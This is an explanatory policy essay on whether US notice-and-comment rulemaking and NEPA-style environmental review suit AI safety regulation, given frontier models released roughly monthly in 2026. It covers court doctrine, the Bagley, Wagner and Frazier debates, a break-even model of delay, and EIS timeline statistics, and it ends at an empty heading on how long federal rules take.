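# Public Participation and Speed in AI Safety Regulation

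## How public comment and environmental review work, and how fast AI models are released

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule usually has to publish a draft first and let anyone comment on it, a procedure called notice and comment. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, an agency that wants to approve a mine or fund a highway usually has to study the environmental effects first and publish the study. Both requirements give people procedural participation, the legal right to hear of a planned government decision, to comment on it, and to have the agency consider the comment before the decision is final.

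These steps can take a year or much longer, and AI companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Suppose an agency had proposed a safety rule for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, on 24 November 2025. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, that day. If the agency had finished the rule in exactly a year, Anthropic would have replaced its best public model six times before then, according to the dates in its *Release notes* (2026). Some rules, such as a duty to report serious accidents, would still work because they do not depend on which model is involved. But a rule that names particular dangerous abilities, or sets a pass mark on a particular test, could be out of date before it took effect.

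### Notice and comment, step by step

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 describes the public comment procedure in a few sentences, and courts have since supplied most of the detail. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The US Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, a guide to the case law, says the notice must give the nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. The notice must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Courts generally expect the agency to disclose the scientific data behind the proposal too, so that the public can criticise it.

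Then the comment period opens, and anyone may submit written data, views or arguments. The agency can also hold a hearing, but for most rules it takes only written comments.

The APA requires an agency to consider the comments it receives but does not explicitly require it to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges added that requirement. Starting in the 1960s and 1970s, courts treated an agency's silence as a sign of unreasoned decision-making, and in 1977 a federal appeals court faulted an agency for leaving "vital questions" from the comments completely unanswered. The Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), calling the reply a procedural duty under the APA itself. The duty covers only significant comments, such as those raising a point that could change the rule if correct. An agency need not answer form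 letters that just say "I object", however many it receives.

The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, where in practice it answers the comments. The final text may differ from the proposal, so the agency can act on comments without starting again. But the change has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the notice, meaning that interested people should have anticipated it. When the Federal Aviation Administration wrote a rule on remote identification of drones, it favoured measuring altitude by air pressure but also asked for comments on satellite positioning. Its final rule required only the satellite method. A drone user sued, and in 2022 the court upheld the rule because the request for comments had given the public fair notice. If a final rule is not a logical outgrowth of the notice, the agency needs a supplemental notice and a second round of comments.

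This may be the most awkward step for a fast-moving technology. If a new model appears halfway through the rulemaking and makes the proposed safety test look too easy, the agency can tighten the test only as far as its original notice gave warning. The agency can include several options in the notice, but courts also reject notices so general that nobody knows what to comment on. So when the agency writes the notice, it has to guess what range of models it will face by the time the rule is final.

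An agency does not need notice and comment for interpretations of existing law, statements of policy or rules about its own organisation. The good cause exception also lets it skip notice and comment when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

### The three levels of environmental review

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions", which include permits and funding as well as the government's own projects. It does not govern a company's release of an AI model if the release involves no federal permit or federal money. NEPA is still a useful precedent because agencies have spent more than fifty years studying environmental effects and hearing from the public before acting, under threat of lawsuits, and researchers have collected a good deal of quantitative data on the results.

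Most actions get very little review. Under a categorical exclusion, an agency decides in advance that a type of action normally has no significant effect on the environment, and can then approve each case without further study unless something unusual about the site calls for it. At least 95% of actions subject to NEPA receive categorical exclusions, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The public can usually comment when an agency creates an exclusion, but usually has no say when the agency applies it to a particular project.

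If no exclusion applies, and the agency expects no significant effects or is unsure whether there will be any, it writes an environmental assessment (EA). About 4% of actions get one. The law generally limits an EA to 75 pages and one year. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or concludes that the effects may be significant.

In that case the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the fullest review. About 1% of actions or fewer receive one. An EIS covers the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, the resources it would permanently commit, and a reasonable range of alternatives. The general limits are two years and 150 to 300 pages, though appendices don't count toward the page limit and the lead agency can extend the deadline. The agency must ask for comments when it announces that it will prepare an EIS, and agencies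 have typically also published a draft for comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

Agencies can also split the work into two stages, an approach called tiering. They first conduct a programmatic review, which covers a whole plan or a group of related projects. They then use it as the basis for shorter reviews of individual projects, which cover only the issues specific to each site.

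None of these reviews requires the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court has said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency can find that a road will damage a wetland, describe the damage in detail, respond to everyone who objected, and still build the road, unless another statute forbids it.

For nearly five decades, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, kept one set of NEPA regulations for the whole government. It removed them all, effective 11 April 2025, through an interim final rule, which an agency issues before taking comments. Individual agencies now write their own procedures.

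### How a gap in the record becomes a lawsuit

People enforce these requirements by suing, as no inspector checks whether an agency read its comments. NEPA contains no general right to sue, so most plaintiffs rely on the APA, which lets a judge set aside an action that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The judge reads the administrative record (the file of studies, comments and replies) and normally accepts the facts as the agency found them. The judge then decides whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself, not whether the project was a good idea.

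Suppose that during the comment period for a mine, a fishing club submits a study suggesting that runoff will kill the trout in a stream where its members fish, and the final EIS never mentions the study. The members have standing because they face a concrete harm and a court order might lead the agency to reconsider. Once the decision is final, the club can sue, arguing that the agency "entirely failed" to consider an important aspect of the problem. It does not have to prove that the trout will die. The agency could probably have defeated the claim by including two careful pages on why the study was wrong. An agency is also open to challenge if its EA finds no significant impact on little evidence, because opponents can argue that it was required to prepare a full EIS.

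If the club wins, the court ordinarily vacates (cancels) the decision, though it may instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the decision in place. Injunctions are less common because the judge must also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. Whatever the remedy, the agency can redo the analysis and then approve the same mine.

Courts generally expect plaintiffs to have raised their arguments during the comment period, and a judge may refuse to hear them otherwise. Lawyers therefore have reason to write long comments, with a later court case in mind as well as the agency, and agencies have reason to answer at length. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court tried to ease this pressure by telling judges to defer to agencies on NEPA reviews and to consider only whether the agency reasonably analysed the project at hand.

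Since 2023, a project's sponsor has also been able to sue if the agency misses a deadline. The early results are discouraging for sponsors who want faster reviews. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a mine in Montana, asked a court in February 2024 to enforce the two-year limit. Six months later, the court ruled that the request was premature because the agency might still meet the deadline or extend it. The EIS appeared in June 2025.

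### The 2026 release calendar

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of the models that a frontier safety rule would cover. The calendar below lists only the new top models that these companies made generally available, and leaves out cheaper versions and models for selected customers.

| Company | Model | Release in 2026 | Weeks since its previous top model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
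| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | about 9, to the June preview |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 11 |
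| Google | Gemini 3.5 | May | about 25 |

Anthropic's dates come from the company itself, the last of them from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI announced its newest model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the programmer Simon Willison noted it the same day in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The September date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the July date for GPT-5.6 comes from Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). A limited group had received GPT-5.6 in June, two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Google's dates start with Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, from *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). Google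 DeepMind's news feed (2026) places Gemini 3.5 in mid-May, and Gemini 4 followed later in the year.

The median gap between one company's releases is about ten weeks. Google's cycle is slower, and the two-week gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is unusual because Fable began a new and more expensive line. The three companies' ten launches fall within 41 weeks, so a regulator who watches all three sees roughly one a month.

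A version number reveals little about how much a model has changed. Although its number suggests a minor update, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a hard coding test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. The gain on another test of office work was under five points, so an agency could not have predicted from the release schedule which abilities would improve sharply.

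Companies also make their own safety decisions at this pace. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too disruptive for anyone but a handful of organisations, then released a public version with added safeguards less than three months later. Anthropic suspended access to that version, Fable 5, three days after launch and restored it on 1 July, so the period from launch to restoration was 22 days. OpenAI said it released GPT-5.6 in phases partly because benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

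### Four things a procedure might do

Whether any of this procedure is worth keeping for AI depends on its effects, and people who argue about it often have different effects in mind. It might change the decision, improve the results, make people more willing to accept the outcome, including those who lost, or delay everything. A procedure can have any one of these effects without the others, and evidence for one is often useless for judging another.

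Researchers can look for changes prompted by public comments fairly easily by comparing the proposed rule with the final rule and seeing which differences match a comment. This comparison misses cases where an agency expects a hostile comment and fixes the problem before publishing the proposal, even though the procedure has worked. It can also lead researchers to attribute a change to a comment when the agency had already planned it.

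A comment can make a rule worse, for example if it came from a company that wanted a loophole. To show improvement, a researcher needs real-world results, such as cleaner water or fewer accidents, and an estimate of what would have happened without the procedure. This evidence is much harder to get, and legal scholars mostly argue instead from how the procedure could improve rules, without measuring whether it does. Levin cites Jonathan Weinberg's plausible argument that officials start with incomplete information and unexamined biases, which exposure to a broad range of views can help correct.

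Acceptance is an attitude, so evidence of it has to come from asking people or watching how they behave. In theory, an agency that gives reasons treats the losers as people who deserve an explanation. Weinberg doubts that the process treats citizens equally, because officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants, and much of the bargaining excludes the public. A process could therefore win acceptance while giving most people little influence. It could also improve a rule that everybody still resents.

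Delay is the easiest of the four to measure, since agencies date their documents. It is harder to tell how much of the delay the procedure causes, because large, contested projects would take longer than small ones under any procedure. The same delay also matters more for some decisions than for others. Two years of review is short compared with the life of a dam, but at the 2026 pace a single AI company would make about ten releases in that time.

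## Arguments for and against procedure, and when delay is worth it

Officials who write a safety rule usually know less about the product than the company that makes it, which is one reason to make them seek information before they act. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that asking developers to assess a project's effects in advance helps most when those effects are hard to measure, the developers have little incentive to investigate them, and the public has no other way to find out. Selbst thinks AI fits this description. A comment period is a weaker tool because it invites evidence but doesn't require anyone to provide it. A company that knows its model can help with cyberattacks may comment at length on the cost of a rule without mentioning that capability. But security researchers and rival companies can also comment, and they may know things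 the agency doesn't.

Procedure also restrains officials who act out of spite or favouritism, because they have to give reasons that a judge will accept. *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (Mechanick, 2026) gives recent examples. When the Trump administration tried to stop work on a wind farm that was 80% complete, a court blocked the order within a month, calling it "the height of arbitrary and capricious action". A judge also used the APA to protect New York City's congestion charge. AI companies may come to want the same protection. LawAI, a legal research institute, complained in 2026 that a frontier model had apparently caught the US government by surprise, and that officials had improvised a heavy-handed response with no due process for the company.

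A subtler danger is capture, in which a small, well-organised group sways an agency's decisions at the wider public's expense. In theory, open comments and published reasons make capture harder to achieve and easier to detect. Lawyers also argue that procedure gives an agency legitimacy, because people accept its power more readily if it has to listen to them first.

### Bagley's reply

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that procedure does much less to promote legitimacy and prevent capture than lawyers assume, and sometimes has the opposite effect on both. He accepts that particular procedures can help particular agencies, but he objects that lawyers take the benefits for granted and rarely weigh the drawbacks.

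On legitimacy, Bagley points to agencies that do well without the usual procedures. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without notice and comment, yet in a 2018 poll 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and only 19% unfavourably. The IRS ignored many procedural rules for years, and people kept paying their taxes. These examples show that an agency can win acceptance without notice and comment, though Bagley himself notes that popularity and legitimacy are different. They are less helpful for judging a new AI regulator, which would have no record of competence.

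Bagley's best example is a rule on which wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. The agencies first proposed a standard of "reasonable proximity" to other waters and asked whether people would prefer fixed distances. They received over a million comments on the rule and reviewed 1,200 scientific studies. Most commenters on this point found the standard too vague, and the most common request was for a clear limit, so the agencies put distances in the final rule. Several states then sued, arguing that the distances were not a logical outgrowth of the proposal, although many of those states had asked for them. A federal appeals court blocked the rule nationwide in 2015. By the time Bagley wrote, further lawsuits had left about half the states under the new rule and half under older ones.

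In his argument about capture, Bagley notes that everyone has the same right to comment but few can afford to use it well. He cites a study of ninety federal rules on toxic air pollution in which industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. Lawsuits do little to correct this imbalance. Of the 106 challenges to rulemaking that Bagley counted in the Washington, DC, federal courts in 2015 and 2016, regulated companies or their trade associations filed roughly 62%. A captured agency may also do nothing, and courts rarely review inaction. If AI companies captured their regulator, it might never propose the rule they feared, and the public would have nothing to comment on.

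Bagley is more confident about the drawbacks of procedure. Every extra step needs the attention of a few busy senior officials, so even a small requirement can hold up several projects. Delay gives opponents time to lobby or wait for the next election. About one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so officials spend time protecting their rules against lawsuits or weaken the rules to avoid being sued. Bagley would treat new procedures with suspicion and cut many old ones. Agencies could still hear from the public in other ways, such as by appointing public representatives or asking for short briefs on each side of a question.

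Mechanick agrees that procedure has made government slow but thinks critics have spent too long asking whether there is too much of it instead of which combination works best. He would keep the APA's basic duties to take comments and give reasons, and repeal most of the laws since the 1960s that require additional studies or hearings, including NEPA. One of his examples is a Federal Trade Commission rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, which took more than five years and three oral hearings before a court threw it out because the agency had missed an early analysis. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, admires Bagley's article and adds that the APA's text should determine which procedures bind agencies. Judges have added so many requirements to that short text that treating it as the limit could remove much procedure without any new law.

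### Ossification and information capture

Critics of procedure also argue that adding more of it makes rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies make too few rules or avoid the process, a claim known as the ossification thesis. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, described a process burdened by analysis and outside review, and warned that agencies were starting to look for less participatory ways to regulate. An AI agency might do the same by issuing informal guidance or negotiating privately with companies, in which case the public would have few rules to comment on, even if its rights to comment were strong.

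McGarity objects to the extra procedure that has accumulated on top of the original Administrative Procedure Act model, but praised the model itself in testimony to the US Senate for letting affected people take part directly in making policy. Scholars disagree about whether the added procedure has slowed rulemaking. Researchers who counted federal rules over several decades found that agencies issued many of them, and fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the claim concerns the largest rules, and that agencies may be issuing many weak rules in place of a few strict ones.

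Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how a flood of information can give one side control of a rule, which she calls information capture. An agency cannot tell in advance which comments a judge will later consider important, so it has to deal with all the substantive ones. The law does not limit how much companies send or require them to make it readable.

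As the record grows, groups with less money can no longer afford the experts to read it and drop out. The agency then hears mostly from one side, which is also the side most likely to sue, so it has good reason to give way. A participant can therefore win by wearing its opponents down, without persuading them. Wagner stresses that all this can happen even when the officials are determined to resist and the companies have no plan to overwhelm anyone.

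AI safety rules look vulnerable to this because they are technical and the companies hold most of the relevant test results. Language models also make it easy to write a very long submission, although agencies can use them to help read one. Wagner would keep public participation but change the incentives. Courts could defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part vigorously, and agencies could limit the length of submissions or pay for someone to represent the public. She also suggests letting officials draft policy early on without involving interest groups or facing the threat of a lawsuit.

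### How the argument reached AI

Critics of AI regulation have borrowed an argument from the abundance movement, whose supporters blame accumulated procedure for shortages of housing and infrastructure. Frazier applied it to AI in *From Paralysis to Progress*, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that only people with a large stake have the time to use procedures, so homeowners attend zoning hearings but the people who might move into new housing do not. He also argues that long environmental reviews use up money and expertise that could have gone into the projects. He concludes that lawmakers should presume new AI procedures will cause "procedure-induced paralysis", in which small developers give up, move elsewhere or sell themselves to larger companies. He proposes that governments set measurable outcomes for safety and fairness and let companies choose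 how to meet them.

Frazier does not measure this effect in AI, and his examples differ from NEPA in whom they bind. The audits New York was considering and the reports Colorado required are duties on companies, whereas notice and comment is a duty on government. If a court makes an agency take comments again, companies can keep releasing models in the meantime. Bagley wants less procedure so that agencies can regulate more effectively, and Frazier wants less so that companies can build more, so a reader can accept either argument and reject the other. Measurable outcomes are also hard to use for the gravest risks, because an agency can't wait to count biological attacks the way it can count unfair loan refusals.

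Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, raises a different worry, that other interests will take over a safety law once it exists. He argues that environmental campaigners won the legal powers they wanted in NEPA, and that the law now obstructs clean energy. He says oil and gas had exemptions that solar and wind farms lacked, and that compliance costs hurt a small clean-fuel company far more than they hurt Shell. AI safety campaigners might likewise win a law that large AI companies later use against smaller ones.

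This could happen, but NEPA is only one example, and Tabarrok would need to show that AI law is more likely to follow it than to follow the Clean Air Act. Mechanick considers the benefits of that act enormous, and he distinguishes laws that limit a harm from laws that require a study or a hearing. A duty to install a particular safeguard gives opponents fewer openings than a duty to consider every important effect, though it can still cause delay. Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* warns about NEPA with the story of a dam begun in 1967 and finished only in 1979. But when the Supreme Court stopped that dam in 1978 to protect a small fish, it relied on the Endangered Species Act, which forbids some harms outright.

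Other writers want to copy NEPA. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) treats the EIS as a model for documenting AI, and adds that developers should update the documents as a system changes. Selbst expects companies' profit motive and fear of liability to weaken any early search for harms. He still sees value in the paperwork, because regulators could learn from it even if companies complied only partly.

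In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, Dean Ball argues that an impact assessment suits a program with one job, such as scoring a bank's loans, but not a general-purpose model. He imagines a dentist who asks a model for help with paperwork and within a minute has a new pricing system as well. The dentist would have to describe the intended uses before learning what the model could do. A reader replied that it would be irresponsible for a dentist to adopt such a system without understanding it, which is fair but doesn't show that an assessment would help. The researcher Christian Sandvig raises a related doubt, recorded on openparliament.ca, that many of AI's harms may be impossible to foresee and so can't be covered by an advance assessment.

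Arnold and Musser (2023) argue in *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* that procedure can make a law effective. Injured stagecoach passengers could sue, but until the mid-19th century the rules of evidence barred them from testifying in their own cases. Injured factory workers had little hope of compensation until states replaced lawsuits with a simpler claims system. In 1991, Congress let individuals sue over junk faxes and robocalls, which no agency could have policed alone. Arnold and Musser conclude that lawmakers regulating AI should decide early who can sue, what plaintiffs must prove and who will hear the case.

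These examples concern enforcement after a law exists, so they do little to weaken Bagley's case against slow rulemaking. They show that a person can want less procedure before a rule and more ways to enforce it afterwards. These aims conflict somewhat, because a right to sue helps victims but can also create litigation leverage, the bargaining power that comes from being able to delay a decision by suing, even when the suit would probably fail.

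Some advocates of speed would drop safeguards altogether to win a technological race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that AI's security problems require stronger rules. Slow rulemaking can leave a similar gap in safeguards while it lasts. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

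### A break-even model

Much of this dispute is about how much procedure improves a rule and how much of the rule's useful life it uses up. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has argued that for some rules the benefit of getting it right could easily justify the delay, even with trial-style hearings. The model below is only illustrative, but it gives a rough way to identify those rules.

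Suppose a rule will matter for L months, counted from the day the agency could first issue it. After that, the technology has moved on and the rule does nothing useful. Without procedure, the rule does q0 units of good each month, so its total value is q0 × L. Procedure delays it by d months and raises its quality to q1, for a total of q1 × (L − d). Procedure therefore pays if

q1/q0 > L/(L − d).

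Here d is 13 months, a realistic delay for a federal rule. The third column of the table adds the risk of losing in court, which is explained below.

| Months the rule matters (L) | Quality ratio needed, ignoring lawsuits | Quality ratio needed, with lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 or fewer | procedure cannot pay | procedure cannot pay |
| 24 | 2.18 | 1.45 |
| 36 | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| 60 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
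| 120 | 1.12 | 0.75 |

A rule that matters for ten years has to become only 12% better to justify the wait. A two-year rule has to become more than twice as good, and a one-year rule would expire before it took effect. So an agency could reasonably consult for a year on a rule that might last ten years, such as a duty to report serious AI accidents, and use a faster method to set the pass mark on a particular test within the same safety programme.

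Lawsuits affect whether waiting is worthwhile because a fast rule may be more likely to lose in court. Suppose the fast rule has a 0.6 chance of surviving and the slow one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each rule's benefit by its chance of surviving reduces by a third how many times better the slow rule must be to justify the delay, from 2.18 to 1.45 for a rule that matters for two years. If the rule matters for more than 39 months, waiting is worthwhile even if the comments improve nothing.

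Both chances of survival are assumptions, and the slow rule's 0.9 is generous. If one in three challenges succeeds, a rule that is certain to be challenged has about a two-thirds chance of surviving. A 0.9 chance would fit a rule that faces a challenge only 30% of the time. If opponents are sure to sue over the slow rule too, and its chance is therefore the average two-thirds, the required ratio for a two-year rule goes back up to 1.96. The model also assumes that a rule that loses in court does no good. If a losing rule, fast or slow, instead works for a year before a court cancels it, the ratio in the original example rises from 1.45 to 1.75.

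An agency can also act first and consult afterwards, as it does with an interim final rule. The rule then has the lower quality for the first d months and the higher quality for the rest, for a total value of q0 × d + q1 × (L − d). Suppose comments would make a two-year rule 50% better, and count the original quality as 1. Ignoring lawsuits, the fast rule is worth 24 units, the slow rule 16.5, and acting first and revising later 29.5. The last option beats waiting because the first rule does some good in the meantime, and beats the plain fast rule because the agency still learns from the comments.

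That result depends on the agency actually revising the rule. Once a rule is in force, companies have paid to comply with it, and some may like that it hinders competitors. Officials have defended it in public and have other work to do. Repealing it usually takes another round of procedure. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives an example. US truck drivers must put warning triangles on the road when they stop, and regulators had not yet approved a substitute for trucks with no driver. Frazier also notes that between 2001 and 2006 nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 existing regulations and changed very little. A later, more encouraging study of hundreds of reviews found that agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of them.

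Lock-in matters most for long-lived rules. If comments would improve a ten-year rule by 50%, acting first is better than waiting only if the chance of a real revision is above about 76%, because without a revision the worse rule would stay in place for nearly nine more years. For a two-year rule with the same improvement, acting first is better even if the agency never revises it. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. These guard against lock-in, though he concedes that lawmakers can renew a law without seriously reviewing it.

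*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation now and building up the government's ability to regulate competently later. In the model, this preparation could shorten d once the need for a rule became clear. It would help much less if the agency then had to start a year of procedure.

The model weights every month equally, which may be wrong for AI. If 80% of the harm that a rule could prevent would occur in the first 13 months, the slow version would have to be five times as good, however long the rule lasted. The model also leaves out staff time. An agency that spends a year perfecting one rule may have nobody free to write the next. Proponents of the ossification thesis emphasise this problem.

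The calculation also omits legitimacy. If companies and voters see a rule as an imposition, companies may comply grudgingly and the next government may repeal it, so consultation could lengthen L as well as raise quality. People may also value a fair hearing for its own sake, and that value can't be measured in months of earlier protection.

Finally, a rushed rule can do harm. An agency might require a test that leads companies to hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it. Suppose such a rule does half a unit of damage each month, and a version improved by consultation would do one unit of good each month. Over two years, keeping the rushed rule loses 12 units, replacing it with the better version after 13 months gains 4.5, and having no rule until the better version is ready at 13 months gains 11. The case for acting first therefore depends on officials being fairly sure that their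 first attempt will be better than no rule.

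## How long reviews and rules take

The case for waiting depends on how many months procedure adds. The break-even model assumed 13, but nobody has measured the number directly. Researchers have instead measured the total length of environmental reviews and rulemakings. Their studies use different start and end points, so the same rule could appear to take 18 months in one study and more than five years in another.

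### Environmental impact statements

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) has the fullest government-wide figures, covering 1,903 environmental impact statements (EISs) that agencies completed in those years. It measures the time from when an agency publishes a notice of intent to prepare an EIS until it publishes the final EIS.

| Year of final EIS | Median time | Share finished within two years |
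| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The median fell by nearly 40% in five years. Part of that drop was a return to earlier speeds, since the 2024 median was only 20% below the 2010 median.

Critics of NEPA can quote much larger numbers by using the mean, because a few reviews last more than a decade and raise the mean without moving the median much. If five reviews take 1.5, 2, 2.2, 3 and 13 years, the median is 2.2 years and the mean is 4.3. In the Council's data, agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14. For 2021 to 2024, the median time from the notice of intent to the record of decision (the agency's formal choice) was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8. *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses* (Johansson,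 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) contrasted a two-year deadline with an average of about four years when it proposed new NEPA procedures in June 2026.

The Council prefers the median because it describes a typical statement. The median makes sense for predicting how long an ordinary project will take, but an investor deciding whether to put money into a mine also cares about the chance of a ten-year wait, which the median doesn't show.

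The Council's review times include periods when nobody is working on the review, such as when a sponsor loses its funding or an agency stops to deal with a local dispute. The Council does not subtract these pauses because agencies have not consistently recorded them. A four-year review could therefore include two years of study and two years of waiting for money.

The yearly figures also cover only the statements that agencies finished that year. Suppose an agency starts ten reviews in 2022, finishes six by the end of 2024 and gets stuck on the other four. Its 2024 median will look good because the four slow reviews count only once they finish, and never if the agency withdraws them. The Council suggests that researchers use a statistical method called survival analysis to follow all the reviews that began in a given year, including the unfinished ones. It also warns that its own approach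 will not show the full effect of recent reforms for several more years, because agencies began many of the latest statements before the reforms.

The Council on Environmental Quality has published three timeline reports, most recently in January 2025, according to its *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*. More recent figures for gas pipelines cover a later stage, from when Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff finish the NEPA documents to when the Commission approves the pipeline. This stage took 178 days under President Biden and 102 days under President Trump, up to 19 December 2025, according to an analysis by the research firm ClearView in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. The Council's timelines end when the review is complete, so they would not include this improvement.

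### Shorter reviews and long projects

Most actions never need an EIS. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes zero-emissions energy, found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. The 91% isn't the share of energy projects that avoid a long review, because many of the exclusions were for administrative tasks or research funding. Almost all the reviews also came from the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management, because other agencies' records are patchy. Larger solar projects were more likely to need an EIS than small ones, so the remaining 9% probably includes many of the projects that matter most.

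EAs usually take longer than exclusions and less time than EISs. The Department of Transportation's EAs took an average of 9.6 months, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. But that average includes only reviews that the department started and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out any that continued past 2023.

Even for projects that need an EIS, the review can be a small part of the wait. Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, reported on large solar and wind projects that finished their reviews between 2009 and 2023. The reviews took about 27 months for solar projects and about 45 for wind projects, measured from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The average for major infrastructure in general was 54 months.

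The researchers also measured the time from the developer's first formal step, such as applying for a lease, to the day the project began producing power. None of the 16 solar projects with a known starting date was running within five years, and four took more than eight. After the record of decision, 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects still needed more than four years to begin operating, so many would have faced a long wait even if the review had been instant. Lawsuits delayed some of them, but developers also had financial problems and probably trouble connecting to the grid.

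Some kinds of projects tend to have slower reviews. EISs that led to a decision between 2010 and mid-2018 took an average of about 4.5 years from the notice of intent. Construction projects averaged 5.2 years and privately backed projects 3.7. After controlling for construction, location and a few other features, reviews of privately backed projects were about twice as likely as other reviews to finish at any given point. Private investors lose money while they wait, which may be why they push the drafting along.

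Reviews also took longer in five states whose own environmental laws give opponents more ways to intervene, even though federal law governs an EIS. Reviews with longer documents took longer too, including the wait for a decision after the agency had finished writing. So there is no sign that a very thorough document speeds up the final decision, although controversy over a highway might cause both a long EIS and a slow decision.

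### Deadlines and page limits since 2023

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set the two-year limit for an EIS and the one-year limit for an EA. An agency that extends either limit must consult the project's sponsor and may add only as much time as it needs to finish. Congress did not say whether the deadlines covered reviews already under way, and the Council had advised agencies to determine this themselves, according to *Reports to Congress on Deadlines under the National Environmental Policy Act* (Mallory, 2024).

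Agencies must report missed deadlines to Congress. In a June 2025 letter, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) passed on reports of 153 late EAs and two late EISs in the law's first two years. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the late EAs.

The counts of late EISs and late EAs are both hard to interpret. Only two EISs were reported late in two years, but an EIS begun on the day the law took effect had until the end of the reporting period to finish, so hardly any could have been late unless the agency applied the deadline to a review it had already started. Agencies write roughly 10,000 EAs a year, so 153 late ones would be a very good record if the count were complete. But the Council relied on voluntary reports and told agencies they need not reply if they had missed no deadlines, so it is impossible to tell which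 silent agencies were on time and which ignored the request.

Since July 2025, a sponsor has also been able to pay 125% of a review's cost to get a deadline of one year for an EIS or 180 days for an EA, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026). It is too early to judge whether agencies will meet those deadlines.

The 2023 law's page limits have had a clearer effect. Among the energy reviews that Zapatka and Landau studied, the median EIS fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed, while EAs, most of which were already short, barely changed in length. About 83% of the later EAs met their 75-page limit, but 35% of the later EISs exceeded 300 pages, the limit for extraordinarily complex proposals. A page here means 500 words, and appendices don't count, so an agency can comply by moving material into them.

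Some early environmental impact statements (EISs) had fewer than ten pages. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites the risk of lawsuits as a key reason the statements have become longer. A page limit does not remove that risk, and an agency that cuts a section to meet the limit may worry that a judge will notice the omission.

### How long federal rules take

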